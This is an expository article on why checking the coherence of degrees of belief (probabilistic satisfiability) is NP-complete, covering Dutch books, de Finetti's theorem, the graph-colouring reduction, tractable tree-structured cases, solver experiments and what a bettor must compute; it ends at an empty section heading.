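# The computational intractability of full probabilistic coherence

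## Coherent credences, Dutch books and the cost of computation

Probabilistic coherence is a standard of consistency for degrees of belief. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70 per cent likely and a dry day is 50 per cent likely is incoherent, because the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilism is the view that rational degrees of belief must be coherent. The best-known argument for it is that an incoherent person can accept several bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned this point only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and Bruno de Finetti gave it its classical form in 1937.

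The computation needed to check whether beliefs are coherent can grow very fast as the number of beliefs increases. For a few hundred logically connected beliefs, no known method is sure to finish in a practical time. No algorithm achieves full coherence for beliefs about arithmetic.

### Credences, worlds and bets

A credence is a degree of belief in a sentence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The betting argument treats it as a price. In the simplest case, given by the philosopher Alan Hajek, a credence of ½ in heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. More generally, if an agent has credence q in a sentence, a bet on it with stake S costs qS and pays S if the sentence is true, so the buyer gains (1 − q)S or loses qS. The agent is assumed to be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. A separate literature relaxes this idealisation by replacing the single price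 with an interval, so that the agent's buying price is lower than their selling price. The results discussed here concern precise credences, one number per sentence.

The sentences may be basic or compound, with compounds built from basic sentences using "and", "or" and "not". A world assigns true or false to every basic sentence, which fixes the truth of every compound. With n basic sentences there are 2ⁿ worlds, so two give four and ten give 1,024. At n = 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, well above the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

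Nilsson (1986), writing for artificial intelligence researchers, used possible worlds to define the probability of a sentence. Each world has a weight of zero or more, the weights add up to 1, and a sentence's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. A set of credences is coherent if a single choice of weights produces all of them. Let M be a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each world, with a 1 where the sentence is true in that world and a 0 where it is false. The credences p are coherent exactly when Mπ = p for some list π of such weights. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies the problem of deciding whether such weights exist, given the sentences and their credences. This problem is called PSAT.

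Coherence requires only that credences fit together, so coherent credences can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent. The forecast is absurd but coherent. This kind of coherence takes little computation, because an agent can pick one possible world, be certain of whatever is true in it, and never violate the laws of probability. It is difficult to be coherent while holding credences that anyone would want to have.

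### De Finetti's theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose the agent money in every world. De Finetti's theorem is that credences in a finite collection of sentences are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. The Dutch Book theorem, strictly speaking, is only that incoherent credences always admit a Dutch book. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that coherent credences never admit one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

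Conversely, suppose the credences are coherent, and take the weights π that reproduce them. A bet at the agent's own price has an average net value of zero over the worlds under these weights, because the price equals the probability of winning times the stake. Any set of such bets also averages zero. A set that lost money in every world would have a negative average, so no such set exists.

For the other half it helps to think geometrically. With m sentences, each world is a list of m zeros and ones, that is, a point in m-dimensional space. The coherent lists of credences are the weighted averages of these points, and together they fill a solid without dents or holes. An incoherent list lies outside it. Between a point and such a solid one can always place a flat boundary, and the coefficients of the boundary are the stakes of a Dutch book. They are numbers bᵢ, positive for buying and negative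 for selling, such that the bettor's profit

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

is greater than zero in every world j. The proof thus ties every failure of coherence to a particular portfolio of bets. It gives no assurance that anyone can find the portfolio quickly.

### A Dutch book in two bets

Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "A or B". Georgakopoulos and colleagues take these numbers from Nilsson and ask whether they are coherent. They are not, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true and so must be at least as probable as A.

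A bettor who notices this pays the agent $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if "A or B" is true, and sells the agent a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if A is true. Both prices are the agent's own. The bettor is $0.20 ahead before either ticket pays out. The results in the four worlds are as follows.

| World | Bettor receives on "A or B" | Bettor pays on A | Bettor's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
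| A true, B false | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| A false, B true | $1 | $0 | $1.20 |
| A false, B false | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |

The profit is at least $0.20 whatever happens. The bets don't use the credence in B, and setting them up requires no knowledge of the world beyond the meaning of "or".

If the agent keeps its credences of 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, its credence in "A or B" must lie between 0.8 and 1. A value of 0.85 is coherent, for instance with weight 0.25 on the world where both are true, 0.55 on A alone, 0.05 on B alone and 0.15 on neither. The fault and its repair are easy to see in this small case. With hundreds of sentences, the credences may be incoherent when taken all together even though every pair is coherent.

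The theorem is more settled than what a sure loss proves about rationality. The loss is sure only if somebody places and settles the bets, and an agent can decline to bet or never meet a clever bettor. Reversing the two trades above would also give the agent a sure gain, which Hájek calls a "Czech Book", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency that a Dutch book reveals. Whether incoherence is bad in itself or because it loses money affects which computations matter. The agent's difficulty in avoiding incoherence matters either way, but the bettor's difficulty in exploiting it matters only if the problem is the lost money.

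### Logical omniscience

A tautology is true in every world, so its probability is the total of all the weights, which is 1. If an agent has a lower credence q in it, the bettor can make a Dutch book by buying the ticket for $q and collecting $1. By the same reasoning, if one sentence implies another, a coherent agent is at least as confident of the second as of the first. Coherence therefore requires certainty of every logical truth, however long or obscure, and of everything that follows from what the agent is certain of. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience.

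*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a machine whose output is unknown to show how strange the requirement is. If the output depends on a coin toss we haven't seen, thinking won't help and we have to look. But the machine might instead be computing whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. Then there is nothing to observe, and thinking longer would remove the uncertainty, because it is about logic.

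If the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is treated as one more basic sentence, it is true in some worlds and false in others, and a credence of 0.1 is unobjectionable. But a notion of coherence that covers mathematics has to exclude worlds that contradict arithmetic, and the digit is the same in all the worlds that remain. If it is a 7, the sentence follows from the axioms, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, and a coherent agent must be equally certain of both. If it is some other digit, the agent's credence must be 0. The agent must therefore be certain whether the digit is a 7 before calculating it.

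An ordinary reasoner who has not calculated the digit would give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as good reasoning when the digit is too remote to calculate, but it is incoherent. A bettor who knows the digit can buy the ticket on it for $0.10 and make $0.90 in every world where arithmetic holds. Without calculating, the reasoner could avoid this loss only by putting all confidence in one digit and happening to be right, which would be coherent but foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that, for an agent with no idea whether some sentence is a logical truth, a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than full confidence. These cases count against treating coherence as a norm for reasoners who have to work things out, a difficulty recognised at least since I. J. Good wrote about it in 1950.

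An ordinary computer can produce this particular digit in moments. But once sentences can include "all" and "some", there is no general procedure for deciding which of them are logical truths. For compounds of finitely many basic sentences, we can decide this by checking every world, but that can take too long.

### Polynomial time and NP-completeness

Computer scientists usually draw the line between practical and impractical at polynomial time, meaning a running time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 300, a method that takes n³ steps needs 27 million, which a modern computer can do in under a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to finish. The line is rough, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial and still useless. However, it does not depend on the make of the computer, and it has been a useful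 guide.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time on every input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have a short proof, called a certificate, that can be checked in polynomial time. Satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a sentence is true in some world, is in NP because such a world is a certificate. The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short certificates. Deciding whether a sentence is a tautology is in coNP because a world in which the sentence is false is a certificate for no. Confirming a yes seems to require checking every world. An agent who is certain of every tautology and less than certain of every other sentence in effect decides whether a sentence is a tautology each time it assigns a credence.

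A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield fast methods for all the others. SAT is NP-complete, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that PSAT is too, so the general test for coherence is among the hardest problems in NP.

A tour of Sweden shows how much harder one of the two kinds of answer can be to verify than the other. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 Swedish places, with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anybody with the data could confirm that a trip of that length existed. Showing that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. Researchers could solve this enormous case even though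 the general route problem is NP-complete. NP-completeness is a worst-case notion that concerns methods that must succeed on every input, so many inputs, even most of those that arise in practice, can still be easy.

It also rests on the conjecture that P differs from NP, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the question as open when Eurasia Review covered it in December 2026. Recent results from AI companies bear on the question but do not settle it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard restricted form of SAT, that would refute the long-held hypothesis that the problem takes exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that the algorithm is subexponential, not polynomial, and outside specialists had yet to review the proof when that report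 appeared. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes this as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, long considered a warm-up for it. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

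The October claim is a reason to be careful about calling coherence "intractable". If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method tests every set of credences correctly, but the time required might still grow more slowly than exponentially. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time test exists for credences over finitely many basic sentences, and only the obstacle in arithmetic remains, which has nothing to do with speed.

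If the two classes differ, as most of the field assumes, a reasoner with limited time who wants to do better than dogmatism needs a weaker standard than full coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues propose resistance to betting strategies that a polynomial-time algorithm can produce, and there are rival proposals. Which of these standards can a limited reasoner meet? And are claims about advanced AI still justified if they assume that a sufficiently capable system will have coherent credences because incoherent ones would cost it money?

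## Why checking coherence is NP-complete

PSAT goes back to George Boole, who wrote in *The Laws of Thought* (1854) that probability theory aims to use the known probabilities of some events "to find the probability of some other event connected with them". This requires the known probabilities to fit together, so Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, treats the test for coherence as a first step in Boole's problem. Several people later rediscovered PSAT independently. Theodore Hailperin recounted its history in *Boole's Logic and Probability* (1986) and extended it to conditional probabilities, which Boole's formulation had left out. Nilsson introduced it to artificial intelligence researchers the same year, and early attempts to write a program for it suggested that it was very hard. In 1988 Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that PSAT is NP-complete.

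### One unknown for each world

PSAT is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the weights of the worlds. Each of the m credences gives one equation, and one more requires the weights to sum to 1.

*Probabilistic Satisfiability: Logic-based Algorithms and Phase Transition* (Finger and De Bona 2011) gives an example of incoherent credences. Three friends have a regular table at a bar, and at least two of them are there every night. Each claims to go on only 60 per cent of nights. This gives six credences: 0.6 in each friend's presence, and 1 in each of the three sentences saying that at least one of a given pair is there. The three certainties leave only four of the eight worlds with any weight: the world with everybody present and the three worlds with one friend absent. The equations for these four weights have exactly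 one solution, which gives 0.4 to each world with an absent friend and −0.2 to the world with everybody present. Since a probability can't be negative, the friends can't all be telling the truth.

A weight cannot be negative, so the credences are incoherent. The average attendance also shows this, because the claims imply an average of 1.8 and attendance never falls below 2. Any two of the claims are compatible with the rule about the table.

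Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size, but this one has 2ⁿ unknowns. It is also not obvious at first that PSAT belongs to NP, because the natural certificate for coherence is the list of weights, which is too long to write down when n = 300.

### A certificate with m + 1 worlds

If some distribution reproduces m credences, then so does one that gives positive weight to at most m + 1 worlds. Georgakopoulos and colleagues take this standard fact from linear programming, and it also follows from Carathéodory's theorem in geometry.

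If a distribution reproduces the credences and gives positive weight to more than m + 1 worlds, it can be adjusted to use fewer. Each world corresponds to a column of m + 1 numbers: a 1 for the total, then a 1 or a 0 for each sentence, depending on whether it is true in that world. More than m + 1 such columns must be linearly dependent, so there are changes to these worlds' weights, not all zero, that preserve every credence and the total. Since the changes sum to zero, some are negative. Applying them in a growing proportion until the first weight reaches zero removes at least one world, while the credences stay the same and no weight becomes negative. Repeating this step removes worlds until at most m + 1 are left.

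If an agent has credence ½ in A and ½ in B, a weight of ¼ on each of the four worlds reproduces both credences, but three worlds should be enough for two credences. Adding ¼ to the world where A and B are both true and to the world where neither is, and subtracting ¼ from the other two, changes neither credence. This leaves a weight of ½ on each of the first two worlds and 0 on the others. Under the new distribution, A and B always have the same truth value, which the agent may not believe at all. The distribution proves that the two credences are coherent, but it needn't match the agent's other opinions.

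The list counts as a short certificate only if the weights, which are fractions, are also short to write down. Each weight is a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is the determinant of a matrix of zeros and ones, and Jacques Hadamard found an upper limit for such determinants in 1893. Finger and De Bona use his limit to show that, for k credences of fixed precision, the number of binary digits needed for each weight grows only about as fast as k log k.

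Someone with 300 coherent credences over 300 basic sentences can therefore prove their coherence with at most 301 worlds instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checking the proof takes at most 90,300 evaluations, one for each sentence in each world, plus some addition. This puts PSAT in NP, but it doesn't provide a way to find the worlds. For incoherent credences, the corresponding evidence is a Dutch book, which has to be verified differently.

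### Certainty as a special case

The other half of the theorem, NP-hardness, is easier to prove. Suppose every credence in the list is 1. Then any world with positive weight must make every sentence true, since a world that made one of them false would pull its probability below 1. Conversely, if some world makes all the sentences true, we can give that world all the weight. So these credences are coherent exactly when the sentences can all be true together, and deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, SAT. A fast method for PSAT would therefore give us a fast method for SAT, and hence for every problem in NP.

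Checking coherence can be hard even for an agent whose beliefs are logically simple. The proof does not show this, because its agent is certain of everything on its list and faces only the familiar difficulty of spotting a contradiction. The proof alone therefore leaves room for the objection that the hardness has little to do with probability.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that PSAT can be hard even when the logic alone is easy. A literal is a basic sentence or its negation, and a clause joins literals with "or". When no clause has more than two literals, SAT can be solved in polynomial time. "A or B" means that not-A implies B and not-B implies A, so we can find a contradiction by following the chains of implications and checking whether some sentence leads to its own negation and back again. PSAT with the same limit on clauses, known as 2PSAT, is still NP-complete.

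### Colouring a graph with credences of one third

The proof uses graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that each join two vertices. The 3-colouring problem is to decide whether each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no two joined vertices share a colour. It is a standard NP-complete problem.

Given any graph, we can write a list of credences that is coherent exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring. Each vertex v has three basic sentences, "v is red", "v is green" and "v is blue". The agent's credences are as follows.

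- For each vertex, credence ⅓ in each of its three colour sentences.
- For each vertex, credence 1 that it does not have two colours at once. This takes three clauses of the form "v is not red or v is not green".
- For each edge, credence 1 that its two ends do not share a colour. This also takes three clauses, of the form "u is not red or v is not red".

For a graph with V vertices and E edges, the list has 6V + 3E clauses. A graph with 100 vertices and 250 edges gives 1,350 clauses over 300 basic sentences. The translation is therefore quick, and the result is not much larger than the graph.

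Suppose the credences are coherent. The certainties then hold in every world with positive weight, so in each of these worlds no vertex has more than one colour and no two joined vertices share a colour. Each vertex's three credences of ⅓ add up to 1, so the weighted average of its number of colours across the worlds is 1. Since that number never exceeds 1 in a world with positive weight, it must be exactly 1 in all of them. Each of these worlds is therefore a legal 3-colouring of the graph.

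Conversely, suppose the graph has a legal colouring. Changing red to green, green to blue and blue to red throughout gives a second colouring, and repeating the change gives a third. Joined vertices still have different colours in all three. If each colouring describes a world with weight ⅓, every vertex is red in one world, green in another and blue in the third, so each colour has the required credence of ⅓ at every vertex.

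The clauses alone could not encode the colouring problem. Two-literal clauses can express that a vertex has at most one colour, but "red or green or blue" needs three literals. Without the credences of ⅓, a world with no colours anywhere would satisfy all the remaining constraints. The three credences for each vertex add up to 1, so they require it to have a colour. The difficulty here comes from combining probabilities with easy logic, and it arises even for an agent that can instantly detect every contradiction among its certainties.

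*On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* notes that 2PSAT remains NP-hard under unary coding, which writes numbers as tally marks. Agents therefore cannot escape this hardness by rounding their credences to convenient fractions. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also point out that their construction resembles an earlier one about databases, which showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether separate tables could all come from one master table. The constructions are similar because both problems ask whether pieces that look fine individually could come from a single whole.

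### Four vertices and 42 clauses

The smallest instructive case has four vertices, W, X, Y and Z, each joined to the other three. It has six edges, twelve basic sentences and 4,096 worlds.

| Kind of clause | Example | Number | Credence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vertex has a given colour | W is red | 12 | ⅓ |
| A vertex does not have two colours | W is not red or W is not green | 12 | 1 |
| Joined vertices do not share a colour | W is not red or X is not red | 18 | 1 |

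This makes 42 clauses, of which 27 don't mention Z. Those 27 are coherent, because we can satisfy them by giving weight ⅓ to the world where W, X and Y are respectively red, green and blue, and ⅓ to each of the two worlds reached by rotating the colours. By symmetry, the credences about any three vertices are coherent.

The 42 credences are jointly incoherent, because four vertices that must all differ in colour need four colours, and only three are available. Each colour can belong to at most one vertex, so at most three of the twelve colour sentences are true in any world that respects the certainties. Coherent credences in those sentences would therefore add up to at most 3, but the agent's add up to 4.

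Here the bettor can make a Dutch book by selling the agent a ticket that pays $1 if true on each of the twelve colour sentences, for $4 in all, and on each of the eighteen clauses about joined vertices, for $18. The agent pays $22 in total. If a colour is true of k vertices, its colour tickets pay $k, and one of its six clauses fails for each pair of those vertices. The tickets for that colour therefore pay $6, $7, $7, $6 or $4 in total as k goes from 0 to 4, so the tickets for all three colours pay at most $21. The bettor keeps at least $1 in all 4,096 worlds, including those where the agent's certainties are false.

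The incoherence depends on every pair of vertices. If we remove the three clauses for any one pair, those two vertices can share a colour and the remaining 39 clauses are coherent. With only four vertices, we can see the problem, and symmetry reduces the 4,096 worlds to five cases. A graph with hundreds of vertices and no symmetry has no such shortcut, and if P differs from NP, no general method can decide every case in polynomial time.

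### Conditional credences and richer statements

Conditional credences, such as the probability of a fever given flu, are often more natural to state, but they don't make the test any easier. If y has a probability above zero, a credence of r in x given y means that the probability of "x and y" is r times the probability of y. Both probabilities are sums of weights, so this is again a linear equation.

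The colouring argument also works for conditional credences, almost unchanged. Being certain that u and v are not both red is the same as having credence 0 in "u is red" given "v is red", so we can rewrite each certainty in the list as a conditional credence of 0. Georgakopoulos and colleagues conclude that it is NP-complete to decide whether a set of credences in basic sentences and conditional credences linking pairs of them is coherent.

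Other extensions of the language also don't change the problem's complexity class. An agent might hold that A is at least twice as probable as B without putting a number on either, or that either A has a probability of at least ½ or B has one below ¼. *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (De Bona, Cozman and Finger, 2015) shows that the problem stays NP-complete when statements of probability are combined with "or" and "not", and even when the language includes statements about the probability of a probability, assuming agents are certain of their own credences.

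Statements that involve products of probabilities make the constraints nonlinear. For example, A and B are independent if the probability of both equals the product of their two probabilities. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) reports that earlier work showed that, with such statements, checking coherence is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That is at least as hard as any problem in NP and, as far as anyone knows, harder.

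### When the connections form a tree

The hard cases depend on beliefs that connect in loops. We can see these loops in a graph that has a point for each basic sentence and a line between two points if some clause mentions both. If the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a polynomial-time test exists for clauses of up to two literals. Their method also covers a somewhat larger family, in which the graph has separate points for each basic sentence and its negation and is outerplanar, meaning it can be drawn with no lines crossing and every point on the outside. The running time grows as n⁶ log n, which is polynomial but not obviously practical, since the bound for 300 basic sentences is already in the thousands of trillions of steps.

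Later work found faster methods and more easy cases. In *Easy Cases of Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Andersen and Pretolani (2001) gave a method that runs in time linear in the input length for one family of clauses without cycles, and showed that the problem is also tractable for drawings that are nearly trees. Treewidth, the usual measure of nearness, is 1 for a tree and grows as the connections become more tangled. Ganian and colleagues recently gave a construction for low treewidth that also handles linear comparisons between probabilities.

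It works by replacing one huge table with many small ones. We cover the basic sentences with small overlapping groups, so that every clause falls inside some group and the groups form a tree. For each group, we introduce an unknown weight for each combination of truth values. We then require the weights in each group to add up to 1, the weights to match the given credences, and neighbouring groups to agree on the sentences they share. This is a linear program of modest size. If it has a solution, we can build a full distribution by starting with one group and moving outwards, adding one basic sentence at a time using the next group's probabilities.

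For 300 basic sentences in a chain, where each credence concerns only a sentence and its neighbour, this takes fewer than 2,000 unknowns instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. The number rises quickly as the connections become denser, because adding one basic sentence to a group doubles that group's unknowns. At a treewidth of 20, each of the largest groups already has about two million unknowns.

Agreement between neighbours is enough for coherence only because the groups form a tree. In the four-vertex example, the credences about any three vertices agree with those about any other three, but no distribution fits them all. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) considers an agent that has a probability for each combination of truth values of every pair of basic sentences. Unless P = NP, no list of linear conditions that an algorithm can write out in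 polynomial time guarantees that such an agent is coherent.

How useful these easy cases are depends on who chooses the sentences. An engineer designing an expert system can keep the connections between sentences sparse, but an agent that must give a betting price for any sentence it is asked about can't control those connections, and a few well-chosen questions can create new loops among them.

### How solvers fare

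The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open how often hard instances arise in practice. Researchers have written programs for PSAT since the late 1980s. Most rely on the fact that m + 1 worlds suffice, so they keep only a small set of worlds in memory and repeatedly swap one for a more useful one. *A linear programming approach to reasoning about probabilities* (Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1990) reports success with this method on problems with many dozens of basic sentences and clauses. A year later another group reached 140 basic sentences and 300 clauses.

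Finger and De Bona improved the method by separating logic from probability. Whenever a compound sentence has an uncertain credence, they introduce a new basic sentence to stand for it and assign the credence to that sentence. The problem then consists of a set of certainties and a list of k uncertain credences in basic sentences. Their program begins with k + 1 worlds that match the credences but may violate the certainties. It then calls a SAT solver, a program for ordinary satisfiability, to find a world that satisfies the certainties and can replace one that violates them.

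For the three friends at the bar, the program starts with a weight of 0.6 on everybody being present and 0.4 on nobody being present. This matches the three claims but breaks the rule about the table. The SAT solver returns the world in which only the first friend is absent. After the swap, that world has weight 0.4, the world with everybody present has 0.2, and the world with only the first friend present, which the rule also forbids, has 0.4. No permitted world would improve this further, so the program stops and reports that the friends are not all telling the truth.

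The program was tested on random problems with 150 basic sentences, 12 uncertain credences and a varying number of three-literal clauses held with certainty. With few clauses per basic sentence, nearly all the problems were coherent, and with many, nearly all were incoherent. The program was quick in both cases. The slow problems clustered around 3.9 clauses per basic sentence, where the problems switch from mostly coherent to mostly incoherent. Computer scientists call such a switch a phase transition. Ordinary SAT with three-literal clauses has one at about 4.3.

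Away from the transition, the program could handle larger problems. It took 0.76 seconds to find a distribution for a problem with 400 basic sentences, 400 clauses and 50 uncertain credences, and 29.4 seconds to recognise that one with 200 basic sentences, 800 clauses and 100 uncertain credences was incoherent. So even software from 2011 could check some sets of a few hundred connected beliefs. De Bona, Cozman and Finger found the same easy-hard-easy pattern in their richer language, with 50 or 100 basic sentences. They also found that incoherent problems took longer to settle than coherent ones, though they describe their evidence as initial.

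The pattern depends partly on the program, not only on the problem. Finger and De Bona's method, which translates the whole of PSAT into SAT, showed a clear transition on a set of smaller problems. When they ran an older linear programming method on the same problems, it took much longer and showed no transition. Their own method became almost impractical near the transition when there were six uncertain credences instead of four.

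These experiments are good evidence that many instances of an NP-complete problem are easy. They are weaker evidence about any actual reasoner's beliefs, because the problems were random and beliefs about medicine or the weather are not. Real beliefs might be easier to check because they fall into loosely connected topics, or harder because one general belief bears on hundreds of others. The NP-completeness theorem shows that, if P differs from NP, every polynomial-time test gives a wrong answer on some list of credences. It does not establish whether typical or useful sets of credences are hard to check, or at what size checking becomes hard.

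### Storing the whole distribution

An agent can avoid the theorem, at least in theory, by storing a table of every world's weight instead of a list of credences in selected sentences. To check its coherence, we need only confirm that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1. This takes time proportional to the length of the table, so the test is fast by the official definition.

The table doubles in length with every new basic sentence, and with 300 of them the agent cannot store it. The table is also an implausible picture of what most agents believe. Somebody with opinions on 300 questions has perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand credences, and has never considered the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers. PSAT starts from the short list of credences that such a person could write down.

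An agent could instead store a compact description of a probability distribution, such as a network that records how each basic sentence depends on a few others. Credences computed from this description are guaranteed to be coherent, but computing one can be intractable.

An agent could use less computation by storing a few hundred worlds, with weights that add up to 1, and reading every credence off them. To find its credence in any sentence, it would evaluate the sentence in each stored world and add up the weights of the worlds where it is true. This is fast, and the credences are always coherent. The agent is even certain of every tautology without having to recognise it as one, because a tautology is true in every world. In principle, m + 1 stored worlds are enough to match any coherent list of m credences exactly.

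An agent can therefore be coherent with little computation, even without putting all its credence in a single world. The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a list of credences arrived at by other means could come from any such store of worlds. Storing so few worlds also makes the agent's judgement worse, because it gives credence 0 to every world it has not stored, which at n = 300 is nearly all of them. In the small example with A and B, the agent that stores only "both" and "neither" will sell a $1 ticket on "A and not B" for nothing.

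## What a bettor must compute to exploit incoherence

To show that m credences are coherent, an agent must find weights for up to 2ⁿ worlds that satisfy m + 1 equations. To find a Dutch book, a bettor needs only m numbers, the stakes, but they must satisfy 2ⁿ conditions because the bets have to make money in every world. These two linear programs are duals, and for any list of credences, exactly one of them has a solution.

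### Finding stakes and testing them

The three friends at the bar each claim to be there on 60 per cent of nights, and the agent is certain that at least one of any pair is there. A bettor might begin by buying a ticket that pays $1 for each friend who is present, at $1.80 for all three, since at least two of them should turn up. The bettor would lose $1.80 if nobody did, but can cover that risk by selling the agent a $1 ticket on each of the three certainties, for $3 in all. This leaves the bettor $1.20 ahead before any ticket pays out.

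| Friends present | Bettor receives on the friends | Bettor pays on the certainties | Bettor's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3 | $3 | $1.20 |
| 2 | $2 | $3 | $0.20 |
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $0.20 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1.20 |

Testing stakes means finding the world that is worst for the bettor. The cash paid and received at the start is the same in every world, so only the payouts determine which world that is. Each sentence gets a weight equal to the number of tickets the bettor has sold on it minus the number bought. The worst world is the one in which the true sentences have the greatest total weight. At the bar, the greatest total is 1, reached when one or two friends are present, which is less than the $1.20 the bettor has in hand.

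Finding the heaviest world is the weighted maximum satisfiability problem, or MAXSAT. Like PSAT, it is NP-complete even when no clause has more than two literals. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that a fast method for MAXSAT would give a fast method for PSAT. Their proof uses the ellipsoid algorithm, which starts with a region of possible stakes and tests the stakes at its centre. If some world makes those stakes lose, that world's condition rules out at least half of the region. The algorithm encloses what remains in a smaller region and repeats the test.

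After a number of rounds that grows about as fast as m² log m, the algorithm has either found winning stakes or shrunk the region until it is too small to contain any. In the second case the credences are coherent, and the worlds in which the bettor's trial stakes failed to win are enough to reproduce them. For 300 credences, the algorithm takes several hundred thousand rounds, give or take a constant factor, and must solve a new MAXSAT problem in each.

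The fast test for credences whose connections form a tree comes from studying the bettor's problem. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that the bettor can find the worst world by dividing a graph's points into two groups so that the lines between the groups have the greatest total weight. This problem is NP-complete in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time for graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines.

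### Proving that a Dutch book wins

An agent can prove that its credences are coherent by listing at most m + 1 weighted worlds. A bettor can list the stakes of a Dutch book just as briefly, but verifying that it is a Dutch book requires ruling out a loss for the bettor in all 2ⁿ worlds. Checking a proposed Dutch book is a coNP problem because a single world where the bettor loses would immediately refute it.

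Some incoherent credences have short proofs of their incoherence. In the four-vertex colouring example, symmetry reduced 4,096 worlds to five cases. However, unless NP equals coNP, no proof system gives a short, easily checked proof for every incoherent list. If one did, incoherence would belong to NP, and because coherence is NP-complete, every problem in NP would then have short proofs for its no-answers. Most specialists believe that NP and coNP differ, which is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP because P = NP would imply NP = coNP.

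A bettor could therefore hold a real Dutch book and have no practical way to convince a cautious backer that it cannot lose.

### Winning without a proof

Incoherence can be harmful even if nobody can find it, because bets pay out whether or not the bettor has proved anything about them. The colouring credences used to prove that PSAT is NP-complete are an example.

For a graph with 100 vertices and 250 edges, the agent has credence ⅓ in each of 300 colour sentences and is certain of the 1,050 clauses that state the colouring rules. The bettor sells the agent one $1 ticket on each colour sentence, for $100, and two on each certainty, for $2,100. If all the certainties hold, each vertex has at most one colour, so the bettor pays out at most $2,200. The bettor pays that much only if every vertex has a colour, which would give a legal 3-colouring. Each additional colour on a vertex adds $1 to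 the payout but falsifies at least one certainty, which saves the bettor at least $2.

The bettor never loses money, and if the graph has no 3-colouring, the bettor makes at least $1 in all 2³⁰⁰ worlds. Deciding whether the graph has a 3-colouring is NP-complete, but the bettor can write down the stakes immediately without knowing the answer, because the same stakes are right in either case. The only difficulty is finding out whether those stakes form a Dutch book.

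This works because the agent will pay $1 for a $1 ticket on anything it is certain of, and nobody can lose by selling at that price. If the agent had credence 0.99 in each clause, the same tickets would bring in only $2,179, and the bettor would lose $21 in any world that was a legal colouring. A bettor who guesses at stakes usually has to risk a loss against an agent that is certain of nothing.

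A bettor can limit that risk by testing the stakes on a random sample of worlds. If the bets win in all of 1,000 worlds drawn at random, the bettor can be about 95 per cent confident that they lose in no more than 0.3 per cent of worlds. The chance of losing money could still be higher than 0.3 per cent, because the worlds are not equally likely and the bets may lose in some of the more probable ones.

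A bettor can also ignore incoherence and trade on their own opinions. If the bettor's credences are coherent and the agent's are not, the two must disagree about at least one sentence, and the bettor will expect to profit by trading on it. Whether they profit on average depends on whose opinion is closer to the truth. The same bettor would expect to profit from a coherent agent who disagreed with them, so these gains come from better information. The agent can suffer such losses even if its incoherence stays hidden, and becoming coherent would not necessarily prevent them.

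### Questions with a planted answer

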